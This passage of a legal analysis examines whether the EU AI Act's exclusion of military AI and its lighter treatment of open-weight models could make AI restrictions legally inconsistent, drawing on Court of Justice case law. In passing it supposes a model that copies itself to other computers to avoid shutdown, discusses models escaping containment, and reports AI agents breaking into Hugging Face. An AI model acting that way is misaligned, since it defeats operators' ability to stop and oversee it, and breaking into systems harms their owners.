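The steelmakers argued that if the amount of pollution explained which sectors were left out, paper should have been left out before aluminium. The Court did not answer this directly. It compared aluminium only with steel, called the difference substantial and said that the EU could choose whole sectors instead of setting an emissions threshold for each (paragraphs 71 and 72). The Court was stricter with Austria when it ruled on the country's dental clinics 12 weeks later.

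The Court attached conditions to the step-by-step approach. The legislature must choose objective criteria, based on the technical and scientific information available at the time, and must give the Court enough information to check them (paragraphs 48 and 63). It must also review the scheme's coverage at reasonable intervals (paragraph 62). By the time of the judgment, the Commission had proposed adding aluminium and chemicals to the scheme.

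The AI Act's model rules were also new, and the Act provides for regular reviews, so Arcelor would help the EU defend a gap it left in 2024. But the argument from administrative burden would be weak for frontier models, since few companies can afford to train them and supervising one more company would take far less work than supervising 34,000 more installations. The argument from novelty also weakens with time. If the Commission reviewed an exemption several times, found that it covered models as dangerous as the non-exempt ones and gave no reason for keeping it, a challenger could argue that the EU was no longer entitled to the latitude it got in Arcelor.

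### Swedish Match: banning snus but not cigarettes

Snus is tobacco, usually in a small pouch, that the user puts between the lip and the gum. The EU has banned its sale since 1992, except in Sweden, which obtained an exemption when it joined. Cigarettes are more harmful but remain legal. This looks like the dangerous case in the displacement calculation above, since people who can't buy snus may turn to cigarettes.

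Swedish Match, a large snus manufacturer, challenged the ban in the English courts after the EU renewed it in 2014. The New Nicotine Alliance, a charity that promotes less harmful alternatives to smoking, joined the case. According to the extracts in the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *CJEU Case C-151/17 / Judgement*, the charity argued that the ban was an unsuitable way to protect health because it denied smokers a less toxic product.

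Delhomme (2019), in *The Ban on Tobacco for Oral Use Upheld*, explains how the Court reached the opposite conclusion. The judges accepted that snus does less harm than smoking, but nobody could be sure what would happen if the EU lifted the ban. Some smokers might switch to snus, while young people who had never smoked might start using it and perhaps go on to cigarettes. The EU could therefore keep the ban under the precautionary principle. Delhomme notes that this use of the principle is unusual, because the uncertainty was about both how dangerous the product was and whether a policy would work.

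The Court dealt with the consistency objection in two paragraphs (59 and 60), by referring to its earlier finding that snus differed objectively from other tobacco products. Delhomme agrees with the result but thinks the Court should have explained the comparison with cigarettes, because banning only the less harmful product seems incoherent at first sight.

Advocate General Saugmandsgaard Øe offered a better explanation. A ban on cigarettes would drive many existing smokers to the black market, whereas most EU countries had almost no snus users who might turn to it. On this view, the snus ban mainly kept a new market from forming. The same reasoning could support an AI rule that restricts a capability few people have yet and leaves a widespread one unrestricted. It would be less convincing if many developers already had the restricted capability and could easily move to the exempted field.

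### What "manifestly inappropriate" means

In areas that call for complex political, scientific or technical judgments, the Court asks whether an EU measure is "manifestly inappropriate" for its aim. The measure need not be the best one available, and the challenger has to show an obvious error. In Swedish Match, the Advocate General concluded that maintaining the ban was not manifestly inappropriate (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2018), and the Court agreed. In its comments on the judgment, the company complained that the Court applied this limited review even to the basic facts behind the ban, and it called any future removal "essentially a political issue".

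Austria might have won Hartlauer under this standard. Even Advocate General Bot could not tell whether the clinics and group practices were equivalent, so Austria's mistake can hardly have been obvious. A company that challenges the AI Act would have to show more than a comparable effect and a weak explanation.

The difference between the two standards is hard to defend. A national restriction can split the single market, whereas an EU rule usually applies everywhere, which is a reason to watch the member states more closely. The EU legislature also has to find a compromise among 27 governments and a parliament. But neither point matters much to a company that bears a burden when an equally dangerous competitor does not. Delhomme thinks the Court was right to leave the EU discretion over tobacco, and regrets that it does not show the same restraint when member states restrict trade to protect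 health.

The AI Act is meant both to create a single EU market in AI with the same rules everywhere and to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. The tobacco directive had a similar double aim, which helped the EU when Swedish Match objected that member states had more freedom over other tobacco products. The Court answered that the legislature could harmonise the market in stages. The EU could give the same answer about AI, and a court might accept that partial common rules serve the market even if they don't cover some dangers.

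The EU does sometimes lose, however, as it did in Test-Achats (2011). That case concerned a directive that generally prohibited insurers from charging men and women different premiums but let member states keep an exemption indefinitely. The Court declared the exemption invalid because, without a time limit, it worked against the directive's aim of equal treatment. That conflict was plain from the text, and a challenge to the AI Act would probably need a similar one, such as a permanent exemption that covers the very danger the Act is meant to reduce. The EU legislature would also risk losing if it gave no reasons, as Italy gave none for its advertising ban, because Arcelor requires it to demonstrate its criteria.

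### Is the AI Act based on risk?

Such a challenge could draw on the work of Ebers, a professor of IT law at the University of Tartu. In *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argues that important parts of the Act do not follow its stated risk-based approach. Under Recital 26, the rules are meant to match "the intensity and scope of the risks" that AI systems can create. According to Ebers, however, the Act lacks a proper analysis of risks against benefits, relies on little empirical evidence and sorts AI into fixed categories instead of judging risk case by case. He concludes that it regulates some areas too heavily and others too lightly. He also considers the special category for general-purpose models inconsistent with a risk-based approach.

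The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA Europe), which represents technology companies, supported the research, as disclosed on the paper's first page. Ebers says that the views are his own and rest on independent academic work. But companies regulated by the Act have an interest in the finding that it regulates too much, though the paper also finds under-regulation.

A lawyer could cite Ebers to show that the Act doesn't follow its own principle, but would also have to show that the rule is manifestly inappropriate. A rule can be a crude measure of risk without failing that test. The age limit in Fries was crude, since some pilots of 65 are healthier than others of 50. Training compute is also only a rough guide to what a model can do, but a provider can dispute the presumption for its own model and the Commission can designate smaller models, so the category is more flexible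 than the age limit was.

Ebers thinks the Commission can correct most of the Act's problems through guidelines, codes of practice, technical standards and later amendments to the Act's details, and he does not ask the Court to strike it down. Such corrections would also make the Act easier to defend, because a government or institution that adjusts its categories as evidence accumulates can more credibly claim to be proceeding step by step.

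### Who could bring a case?

A company can challenge a national AI rule by breaking it or applying for the required permit, and then arguing before a national court that the rule breaches free movement law. Hartlauer did this when it was refused permits for its clinics. Getting a complaint about EU legislation to the Court of Justice is harder.

The obvious route is a direct action, in which a company asks the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, to annul the legislation. The company must sue within about two months of publication, and the deadline for the original AI Act passed in autumn 2024. It must also show that the legislation concerns it directly and individually. Since the 1960s, EU courts have read "individually" to mean that the measure affects the company because of something that sets it apart from everyone else, much as if the measure were addressed to it by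 name.

Arcelor also tried this route, seeking damages and the annulment of parts of the emissions trading directive in the General Court's *Arcelor SA v European Parliament and Council of the European Union* (2010). Courthouse News reported that the action failed entirely because the directive applied generally and did not target the company. If the world's largest steelmaker was not individually concerned by rules for steelworks, a frontier developer is unlikely to be individually concerned by rules for every model above 10^25 operations. The small number of companies building such models today makes little difference, since others may join them.

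Companies face an easier test for standing when they challenge general measures that are not legislation and need no further implementation, because they have to show only that the measure concerns them directly. If the Commission used its delegated powers to change the compute threshold, a newly covered developer might therefore have standing.

A reference from a national court avoids the standing problem. The cases on steel, snus and pilots all reached the Court this way. EU Law Radar's *Case C-547/14, Philip Morris Brands* describes an earlier tobacco case, in which two tobacco companies asked the High Court of England and Wales whether the government had to implement the 2014 directive if it was invalid. Only the Court of Justice can declare EU legislation invalid, so the High Court referred the question.

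The AI Act offers fewer openings of this kind. It is a regulation, so member states do not have to turn it into national law, and the Commission rather than a national authority enforces the model rules. A developer would need some other genuine dispute, such as Fries's claim for two months' salary. For example, a company that builds on a frontier model might sue the provider for the documentation that the Act requires, and the provider could reply that the Act is invalid.

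A frontier developer's most promising route is probably to wait for a Commission decision against it. A company that is fined, or whose model is classified as one with systemic risk, can challenge that decision before the General Court because it is the addressee. It can then argue that the provision of the Act on which the decision is based is invalid, even though the deadline for challenging the Act directly has passed. If the company succeeds, the court annuls the decision and does not apply the provision in that case. The provision formally remains in the Act, but the Commission could hardly keep enforcing it against others.

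This route became much more useful in August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to impose fines. But a company that does not use it within two months of receiving a decision generally cannot raise the argument later in a national court.

### After a successful challenge

If a national rule is inconsistent, national courts must stop applying it, normally at once. The leading case is Winner Wetten (2010). The mayor of Bergheim, Germany, had ordered a company to stop offering sports bets. German courts had found that the state's betting monopoly did not limit betting consistently, but wanted to keep it in force for a transitional period while the legislature replaced it. The Court of Justice refused, because a national rule that breaches directly applicable EU law cannot take precedence over it, even temporarily.

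This could be serious for a frontier AI licence. Germany's constitutional judges kept the smoking bans in force on their own authority, but a national court that found an AI licensing scheme inconsistent under free movement law could not do the same, even if it thought the scheme was preventing a disaster.

The Court did not rule out every exception. In Winner Wetten it said that only the Court itself could allow one, and it found no overriding reason of legal certainty to do so in that case. In a 2019 case about Belgian nuclear reactors, it accepted that a national court could keep an unlawful measure in force for as long as strictly necessary to avoid a genuine and serious threat to the electricity supply. A government could argue that the danger from an unregulated frontier model is at least as serious, but it would need convincing evidence. The Court has also been more willing to make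 exceptions in environmental cases than in gambling cases.

The consequences are also milder for EU legislation. Everyone must continue to apply it until the Court declares it invalid, and the Court can then maintain its effects while the legislature acts. The Court gave judgment in Test-Achats in March 2011, but the exemption did not lapse until December 2012. The Court removed the exemption and left the general rule in force, so the rule covered more people than before, which is the opposite of what a restricted company would want.

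Austria appears to have responded to Hartlauer by widening its restriction. A 2010 reform required new group practices to obtain authorisation under their own needs test, although it exempted practices that fitted into the sickness funds' existing plans for contracted care. It also eased the rules for clinics that offered only treatments the funds did not pay for.

A frontier developer that sues over someone else's exemption could provoke a similar response. It may be free of the rule for a year or two, until a new version covers everybody. Some developers might be content with that, since their real complaint is that a competitor escapes the cost. A developer that wants no rule at all has reason to sue only if the legislature would be unable or unwilling to extend the rule to the exempted group.

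## Does excluding military AI make civilian AI restrictions inconsistent?

The EU treaties leave national security to the member states, so the EU may be unable to remove the AI Act's exclusion of military AI. This gives a developer challenging a rule a reason to cite the exclusion, because the legislature can't easily respond by extending the rule to the armed forces. A member state that restricts civilian AI but exempts its own forces would find the exemption harder to defend than the EU would, because it has the power to regulate those forces.

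### What the exclusion covers

Article 2(3) of the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, leaves the member states' national security powers untouched. It also excludes AI systems in so far as someone sells, deploys or uses them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion depends on the purpose rather than the owner, so a private contractor's targeting software is outside the Act just as an army's own would be.

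The word "exclusively" might seem to bring a product wholly under the Act as soon as it has one civilian customer. *Recital 24*, which helps courts interpret Article 2(3) but has no binding force of its own, leads to a more complicated result:

| Situation | Does the Act apply? | Who must comply? |
|---|---|---|
| A company sells a system only for military use | No | Nobody |
| A police force later uses that system, even temporarily | Yes, to the police use | The police force, unless the system already complies |
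| A company sells one system for both military and police use | Yes, but not to the military use | The company |
| An army adapts a civilian system for military use | Not to the army's use | The company, for its civilian sales |

The rule for systems that move from military to civilian use looks hard to apply. A police force that adopts such a system must make sure it complies, although the force did not build it and the manufacturer may have kept the design secret.

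Tech Policy Press' *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* quotes Justinas Lingevičius, a researcher at Vilnius University, who warns that the line between civilian and military AI is becoming "increasingly blurred". He notes that some European companies develop military AI and also supply law enforcement. He adds that the Act does not explicitly address dual-use systems, which seems too strong, since Recital 24 covers systems sold for both purposes. But he is right about the blurring, and the exclusion depends on a purpose that companies and governments declare themselves and that outsiders can rarely check.

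National security is also hard to separate from public security, as *The AI Act National Security Exception*, an essay on Verfassungsblog, points out. Software that searches station cameras for terrorist suspects could serve either purpose. The Act does not apply if an intelligence agency runs the software for national security, but it does apply if the police run it to keep passengers safe.

### Does the exclusion free the underlying model?

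The Act distinguishes an AI system, such as a chatbot or a targeting tool, from the general-purpose model inside it. Its opening list of who must comply, reproduced in INNOQ's *Article 2*, names providers of these models separately from providers of systems. The military exclusion mentions only systems. This was probably deliberate, because the exclusion for scientific research expressly covers both systems and models.

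A company that sells a frontier model in the EU must therefore evaluate the model and protect it against theft, even if a defence ministry is its largest customer. The exclusion covers what the ministry builds on the model, which could include a version with fewer safeguards or a system that connects the model to weapons.

It is less clear whether the Act covers a model that a company trains for a defence ministry alone. On a literal reading it does, because the exclusion does not mention models. But the European Commission could then demand documents about the model and test it, which would be hard to reconcile with the promise to leave national security powers untouched. A court would probably protect the ministry from such demands. If the ministry trained the model itself, the Act's duties for general-purpose models might also not apply, because they fall on providers that place a model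 on the market, and the ministry might never do so.

### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted a framework convention on AI in May 2024. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026). The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists no other ratification and no date for the convention's entry into force.

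The European Commission (2025) described two exclusions in its proposal for the EU to join the convention. States need not apply the convention to national security activities, on the understanding that those activities still respect human rights law and democratic institutions. National defence is outside the convention altogether, in line with the Council of Europe's founding statute.

Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls the convention's national security provision a "blanket exemption". The wording quoted by SecurityWeek covers activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", which is wider than the AI Act's exemption for systems used "exclusively" for such purposes. For example, a border agency might use one system both to process visas and to look for foreign spies. The system's provider would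 have to comply with the Act, but a government could argue that it had no obligations under the convention for that system.

A company could hardly attack the convention as inconsistent. The Council of Europe (2024) explains in its report on the text that the convention protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law and does not expressly regulate the AI market. A government might still cite the convention as evidence that excluding military AI is normal international practice.

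That evidence is fairly weak. In Fries, the international age limit for pilots carried weight because experts had debated the risk at length. The convention, by contrast, leaves out defence because the organisation's statute does. The convention also does not subject military AI to other controls, at least in the EU, which has declared that it will apply the convention to private actors through the AI Act.

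### The case for inconsistency

The same companies supply frontier models to civilians and to armed forces. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In January 2026 the French armed forces ministry announced an agreement giving its services access to models from Mistral, a Paris company that also sells to businesses and the public.

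Companies also adapt their models for these customers. Anthropic announced in June 2025 that it had built versions of its Claude models solely for American national security agencies. But an adapted version normally keeps most of the original model's abilities, and probably many of its faults.

A civilian developer would cite Hartlauer to argue that the difference between military and civilian purposes is as superficial as the difference in legal form between Austria's clinics and group practices. A model that tends to copy itself to other computers when it expects its operators to shut it down may do so whether they are planning a military supply route or a supermarket's deliveries. Kanavape, which concerned two forms of CBD, supports the same argument.

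Military use could even be more dangerous than civilian use. An army may connect a model to weapons, keep its failures secret and deploy it quickly because it fears that an enemy will do so first. But armies have long experience of controlling dangerous equipment, and a model on a classified network with no internet connection has fewer places to escape to. It is hard to tell which effect is larger without evidence about particular systems, but under Hartlauer a challenger would probably not need to settle this.

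An exempted military developer also limits how far the civilian rule can lower the risk of a catastrophe, as in the example of the five developers. A strict civilian rule could add to the problem if it led a laboratory to do its riskiest work under a defence contract, with the same researchers and many of the same computers. The laboratory would have to comply before selling the result to the public, but an accident might happen before then.

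### Can the EU plead lack of power?

The EU's best answer is Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which makes national security the "sole responsibility" of each member state. If the EU has no power to regulate military AI, its failure to do so doesn't show that it takes the danger lightly. A court that treated the military exclusion as inconsistent would come close to barring the EU from restricting civilian AI, since any rule the EU could make would have to exclude the armed forces.

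Germany made a similar argument in Carmen Media. The Länder controlled sports betting and lotteries, while federal law governed slot machines in arcades and restaurants, so a Land could not tighten the federal rules by itself. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that a member state cannot rely on its internal division of powers to excuse a breach of EU law, and that the federal and regional authorities had to coordinate as far as compliance required (paragraphs 69 and 70). The Länder had also caused some of the inconsistency themselves, since the number of casinos, which they regulated, had grown from 66 to 81 between 2000 and 2006.

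The Court was more lenient with Germany in Digibet (2014). Digibet, a company with a Gibraltar licence, offered games of chance and sports betting in German on its website. The state lottery company of North Rhine-Westphalia sued it for unfair competition, and a Cologne court ordered it to stop in 2009. From January 2012, while Digibet's appeal was pending, Schleswig-Holstein, unlike the other 15 Länder, allowed online gambling and had to license any applicant from the EU that met certain conditions. It returned to the common rules in February 2013, but the licences it had granted remained valid for a transitional period. Digibet argued that the other Länder could no longer claim to be restricting online gambling consistently.

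The Court rejected this argument for several reasons (German text published by the Landesanwaltschaft Bayern, 2014). It too relied on Article 4(2), but on the protection of national identity and regional self-government rather than national security. It distinguished Carmen Media because that case concerned vertical coordination between a Land and the federal authorities, whereas Digibet concerned horizontal relations between Länder with their own legislative powers. Finally, it found that any damage Schleswig-Holstein's regime did to the consistency of the rules as a whole was limited to one Land and a short period (paragraph 36). The Court's press release, *The more liberal policy adopted temporarily by the Land Schleswig-Holstein* (2014), also emphasises that the policy was temporary.

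Carmen Media is the easier of the two rulings to distinguish from the AI Act. Germany owed a single obligation, which its federal and regional authorities had to meet together. The EU and its member states are separate legal persons, and no rule makes the EU answerable for how each of them runs its armed forces. Germany also relied on its own constitution, whereas the EU can rely on the treaties, which rank equally with the free movement rules and above the Act.

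Digibet helps the EU because it shows that a division of powers protected by Article 4(2) can excuse a gap between different legislatures' rules. But the military exclusion has no end date and applies in all 27 member states, so the EU could not rely on the Court's point that the gap in Digibet was limited in time and place. A challenger would probably be reading Carmen Media too literally if it also objected that relations between the EU and its members are vertical, as they were in that case. When it referred Digibet, Germany's Federal Court of Justice pointed out that neither the federation nor the other Länder could force a Land to legislate in a particular way on a matter within that Land's powers. The EU is similarly constrained on national security, whereas the federal authorities in Carmen Media could have tightened their own slot machine rules.

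A more serious objection is that the EU has more power than the exclusion implies. *The AI Act National Security Exception* argues that the exclusion goes against earlier EU case law and that a future ruling might bring the Act back into line. In Privacy International (2020), for example, the Court held that EU privacy law applied when Britain required telecoms companies to pass data to its intelligence agencies, and that the state could not escape EU law merely by invoking national security. The EU also already regulates how governments buy defence equipment, and could perhaps have required private companies to test AI systems before selling them to an army, while leaving the army free to decide how to use them.

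Recital 24 also justifies excluding military and defence uses on the ground that public international law is the more appropriate framework for lethal force and other military activities. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL, 2022) quotes the same reason from an early compromise text by Slovenia, which then chaired the meetings of EU governments. This reason is stronger for a system that selects targets than for one that escapes during a laboratory test. The law of armed conflict regulates whom an army may attack and by what means, but it has little to do with how a ministry should contain an experimental model in peacetime.

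These objections would probably not defeat the Act. The EU's choice would be unlawful only if it were manifestly inappropriate, and the EU was dealing with a disputed limit on its own powers. A ruling that the exclusion was too wide might also do little to help a civilian developer, because the Court could narrow the exclusion and leave the developer's own duties in place.

### Why a member state cannot use the same defence

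Suppose a member state restricts very large training runs at commercial data centres because it fears losing control of the resulting models, but lets its defence ministry carry out runs of the same size. The state cannot claim that it lacks the power to restrict the military runs, because Article 4(2) gives it the responsibility that the EU lacks. After Carmen Media, it also cannot excuse the difference by arguing that one ministry regulates data centres while another controls military research.

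The court would be deciding only whether the civilian restriction could stand, even if the government objected that it was interfering in national defence. If the government lost, it would have to lift the restriction, justify it properly or impose suitable controls on its own forces. Under either of the first two options, its forces could go on training models as before.

The government would therefore need a substantive reason for the difference. It could say that its forces must understand and counter models that hostile states are developing, which they cannot do under the civilian limit. This reason is serious and not purely economic. It explains why the ministry trains large models, but not why it should do so without safety tests or outside checks, unless the government can also show that such checks would compromise secret work. A government that refused to discuss its military research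 at all would be taking a risk, since Italy's silence badly hurt its position in the advertising case.

### The answer depends on the aim

The first of the five questions about exemptions concerns the restriction's aim. An AI law may have several aims, and the military exclusion is much easier to defend for some than for others.

**Product safety.** A restriction that aims to protect people from unsafe products on the civilian market is consistent despite the military exclusion, whether the EU or a member state makes it. Military systems pose little comparable risk because consumers and employers don't buy them. The exclusion may cover many systems, but it takes hardly anything out of the civilian market. It resembles the exception for German hospital pharmacies, which supplied the hospital and not the general public. Defence policy provides a separate reason for the exclusion. The exclusion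 is permanent, but the Act applies again if someone puts a military system to civilian use. A company might still show that unsafe military systems regularly reached the police without anyone checking them, but that would count against the law's enforcement more than its design.

A rule meant to keep private actors such as criminals and terrorists from using frontier models for cyberattacks or weapons need not cover armed forces. A court would still check that the legislature had not narrowed the aim afterwards to fit the exemption, since the state's actual reason for keeping the age limit was what counted in Petersen.

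The comparable risk comes mainly from theft and leaks. A criminal who steals a military copy of a model gains as much as one who steals a commercial copy, and possibly more if the army has removed the safeguards. The exclusion also covers private contractors, whose employees could misuse a model they hold for a defence project. The Act would apply again once they used it for a purpose outside the exclusion, but too late to prevent the harm. If the defence ministry protects its models at least as well as the law requires companies to, the exemption hardly affects the restriction's aim, however large or permanent it is, and the restriction is probably consistent. If a member state demanded strict security from companies while its own forces were careless with equivalent models, a challenger would have a much better argument that the restriction is inconsistent.

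Military and civilian risks are closest when the aim is to prevent loss of control, because a capable model can cause an accident regardless of why it was trained. Even a small exemption would matter, since one military project could cause the catastrophe the law is meant to prevent. The military exemption is also permanent, and international law provides no detailed supervision of model development.

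Article 4(2) still gives the EU a separate reason for the exclusion. The Act's duties also continue to apply to commercial models that armed forces adapt, so the exclusion leaves out less of the danger than it appears to. With the exclusion, the Act is only partly consistent with the aim of preventing loss of control, but it would probably survive a legal challenge under the lenient standard for EU legislation.

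A member state would probably lose a legal challenge if it imposed a strict limit or a pause on civilian developers and exempted its armed forces without safeguards. It could improve its chances by requiring the defence ministry to follow equivalent rules on testing and containment. A security-cleared inspectorate, independent of the officials running the project, could enforce those rules without publishing anything. The state could also limit the exemption to named military projects, review it regularly, and prevent companies from using defence contracts to continue research that the civilian rule forbids. It could then argue that it was managing the same danger in a different way, much as Germany did with pharmacies run by heirs.

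## Do lighter rules for open-weight models make AI restrictions inconsistent?

A licence or pause that exempted open-weight models altogether would be hard to defend, because once a developer publishes a model's weights (its trained parameters), anyone can run a private copy that no inspector will see. By contrast, a state that exempts its armed forces from an AI restriction can still send inspectors to the military laboratory. The AI Act does not exempt open-weight models altogether. It spares some open-source developers paperwork, but not if their model presents systemic risk.

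### What the AI Act exempts

Article 53(2) exempts providers of open-source models from keeping technical documentation for the authorities and from informing companies that build on the model. Article 54(6) exempts those based outside the EU from appointing a representative inside it. The Omnibus amendments left both unchanged, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

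| Duty | Open-source model without systemic risk | Open-source model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Exempt | Applies |
| Information for companies building on the model | Exempt | Applies |
| EU representative, for foreign developers | Exempt | Applies |
| Copyright policy and summary of training data | Applies | Applies |
| Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, security | Not required, even of closed models | Applies |

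Article 2(12) separately exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences. The exemption does not cover high-risk systems, prohibited practices, or systems subject to the Act's transparency rules, such as chatbots.

Developers of open-source models that present systemic risk have additional duties under the Act, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* expressly states. The exemption in Article 2(12) applies to systems, which the Act treats separately from models. If it covered models too, Articles 53(2) and 54(6) would be pointless, because they would release developers from duties they never had. People sometimes misread Article 2(12) as exempting open-weight frontier models. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Not Covered by the AI Regulation* (Constantino and van der Linden, 2025), for example, wrongly states that Articles 51 to 55 do not cover an open-source general-purpose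 model even if it comes with a potential systemic risk.

Constantino and van der Linden also find it inconsistent that people harmed by an open-source system would have no right to an explanation of the decision. That right covers only decisions based on certain high-risk systems, and Article 2(12) does not exempt those systems even when they are open-source, so the gap seems much smaller than they suggest.

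### Which models count as open source?

Publishing the weights is not enough to qualify for the relief. In guidelines of July 2025, the European Commission (2025) set out what else a developer must do:

- The licence must let anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model. A ban on commercial use disqualifies it, and so does a clause that requires companies with many users to get a separate licence.
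- The developer must not charge for the model, even indirectly. Offering it only on the developer's own website, with paid advertisements, counts as charging. Selling optional support does not.
- Along with the weights, the developer must publish information on the model's architecture and use, including its capabilities and limitations.

The licence may still forbid uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the restrictions are proportionate and based on objective criteria.

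Most of these conditions have little to do with how dangerous a model is. For example, a model does not become more harmful because its developer charges large companies for it. The Commission instead defends the relief because it expects open-source models to contribute to research, innovation and economic growth, and because it considers a model transparent if the developer has published all this information.

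The argument from transparency is only partly convincing. Other developers must keep documentation for the authorities that describes how they trained and tested the model and includes its evaluation results. An open-source developer can meet the Commission's conditions without publishing all of that. The Commission acknowledges a similar problem with training data, which is why open-source developers must still publish a summary of it. A competitor with a closed model could point to the missing test results, but a court is unlikely to find the Act manifestly inappropriate because of gaps in the documentation of less capable models.

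### Capable models below the threshold

The relief matters more if dangerous models escape the systemic-risk category. The presumption above 10^25 operations applies whether or not the weights are public, but several open-weight developers have built strong models with less compute. The research institute Epoch AI estimates training compute and scores models on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests:

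| Model | Weights | Training compute (operations) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | Closed | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | Closed | 3.3 × 10^25 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (December 2025) | Open | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | Open | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |

If these estimates are right, the presumption covers GPT-4 but not Kimi K2.5, which scores 22 points higher. Epoch gives no compute estimate for some newer open-weight models, such as Kimi K2.6, so those models may be above the threshold.

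A closed developer could complain that the Act regulates its model more strictly than a stronger open-weight one. This is an objection to measuring risk by compute, since a closed model trained as efficiently would also fall below the threshold. The Commission can also designate the stronger model, and Article 51(3) requires it to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. If it did neither for years while fining developers of weaker closed models, a challenger could cite *Stoß*, where the authorities' tolerance of riskier games counted against the German monopolies.

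A model falls into the category if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. An open-weight model might therefore stay out of the category by remaining a few months behind the most advanced models, even as it became more dangerous in absolute terms.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on its index, since January. In October 2025 it had put the gap at three months, or about 7 points, so open-weight models were not catching up overall. The gap may be larger than these figures. *How far behind are open models* compared public and private tests and found that public ones underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two.

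The gap between open-weight and closed models may have narrowed for cyberattacks. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reported in July 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed by four to seven months on its cyber tests, compared with six to ten months in earlier internal evaluations. It tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. The model performed about as well on narrow tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February, and matched a closed model from November 2025 on longer attacks against simulated networks. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, also thought GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release, but was significantly less capable than the best closed American models.

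Epoch AI's summary page *Open-weight models* puts the lag for Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, at six to seven months in October 2026. Epoch and AISI used different tests, so this estimate does not show that the gap widened again.

A model can be months behind closed models and still be dangerous. Epoch also found that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. If a government restricts closed models because they can do this, it cannot exempt GLM-5.3 merely because a closed model does it better.

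An open-weight model probably poses a greater risk of misuse than an equally capable closed model. The developer of a closed model can watch for suspicious requests, block accounts, improve the safeguards and withdraw the model, but a developer who has published a model's weights cannot recall them. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that the safeguards of open-weight models are easy to bypass because nobody controls access. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) adds that users can remove the safeguards, and mentions biological as well as cyber capabilities.

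This creates a problem for the Act's security duty. The developer of a closed model with systemic risk must protect it against theft, presumably because someone could use stolen weights to do serious harm, but the developer of an equally capable open-weight model may publish its weights. The EU can answer that every developer must also assess and reduce the systemic risks of placing its model on the market, which should rule out publishing the weights of a sufficiently dangerous model. This answer works only if the Commission enforces the duty strictly enough to prevent such publication. If it let one developer publish a model that it would have required a competitor to protect from theft, the two duties would be very hard to reconcile.

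### A licence that exempted open-weight models

If a member state required a licence to release a frontier model, because criminals might use it for cyberattacks, but exempted anyone who published the weights, a developer would need a licence to sell access to the model but not to give it away. The AI Act may rule out such a law. If it doesn't, a challenger would have a very strong comparator, because the licensed and exempt products could be the same file, whereas the two products in *Kanavape* had different sources.

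The exemption would also encourage developers to switch to a more harmful way of releasing models. A developer refused a licence could publish the model's weights instead, and criminals could then keep copies permanently.

Exempting open-weight models from a pause on large training runs would make even less sense if the pause were meant to prevent loss of control, because a model can cause an accident during training, before its weights are published. A developer could also promise to publish the weights, train the model under the exemption and then decide not to release them.

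An exemption for open-weight models is plausible. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the White House's voluntary 2026 framework reviews certain closed frontier models for cyber risk but reportedly leaves out open-source ones so far. EU law does not apply to that framework, but a member state that turned it into a binding rule would have to justify leaving out open-source models.

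The obvious justification for lighter rules is that open-weight models are less capable. This implies that they don't pose risks comparable to those of closed models, so the justification depends on the facts. Fries supports treating models differently according to how much harm they could do, but this justification no longer applies once an open-weight model reaches the level the state considered dangerous. Based on the measurements above, that could happen within months of the first closed model reaching that level.

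The argument from outside scrutiny is also mostly that open-weight models pose less risk. Independent researchers can examine published weights and find faults the developer missed. That should make later models safer, but it does less for the published model, because nobody can make people who already have copies install a correction.

Openness may help defenders too. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, Hugging Face used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, thinks systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, finds this overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. A hospital can't change its defences as quickly as a ransomware group, which can change tactics in a week. The EU might be able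 to rely on this uncertainty, as it did with snus, but a member state would need evidence that open-weight models help defenders at least as much as they help attackers.

A government can concede that open-weight models are just as dangerous as closed ones and still defend exempting them as a way to support research, because universities need models they can take apart and adapt. The Court has accepted exemptions for reasons unrelated to a restriction's purpose, such as the pensions of East German dentists, but that exemption covered a small, closed group, whereas published weights are available to everyone. The state could instead exempt only models shared with approved laboratories, though this would exclude independent researchers, who often find faults in models and so strengthen the case for openness.

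Competition is also a separate aim, but it is risky for a government to rely on it, because helping local start-ups compete with American companies looks like a purely economic reason. A stronger argument is that hospitals and public services should not depend on a few foreign suppliers that could cut them off. That is closer to public security, but it would have to be the government's actual reason for the exemption.

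### Why a threshold makes the exemption easier to defend

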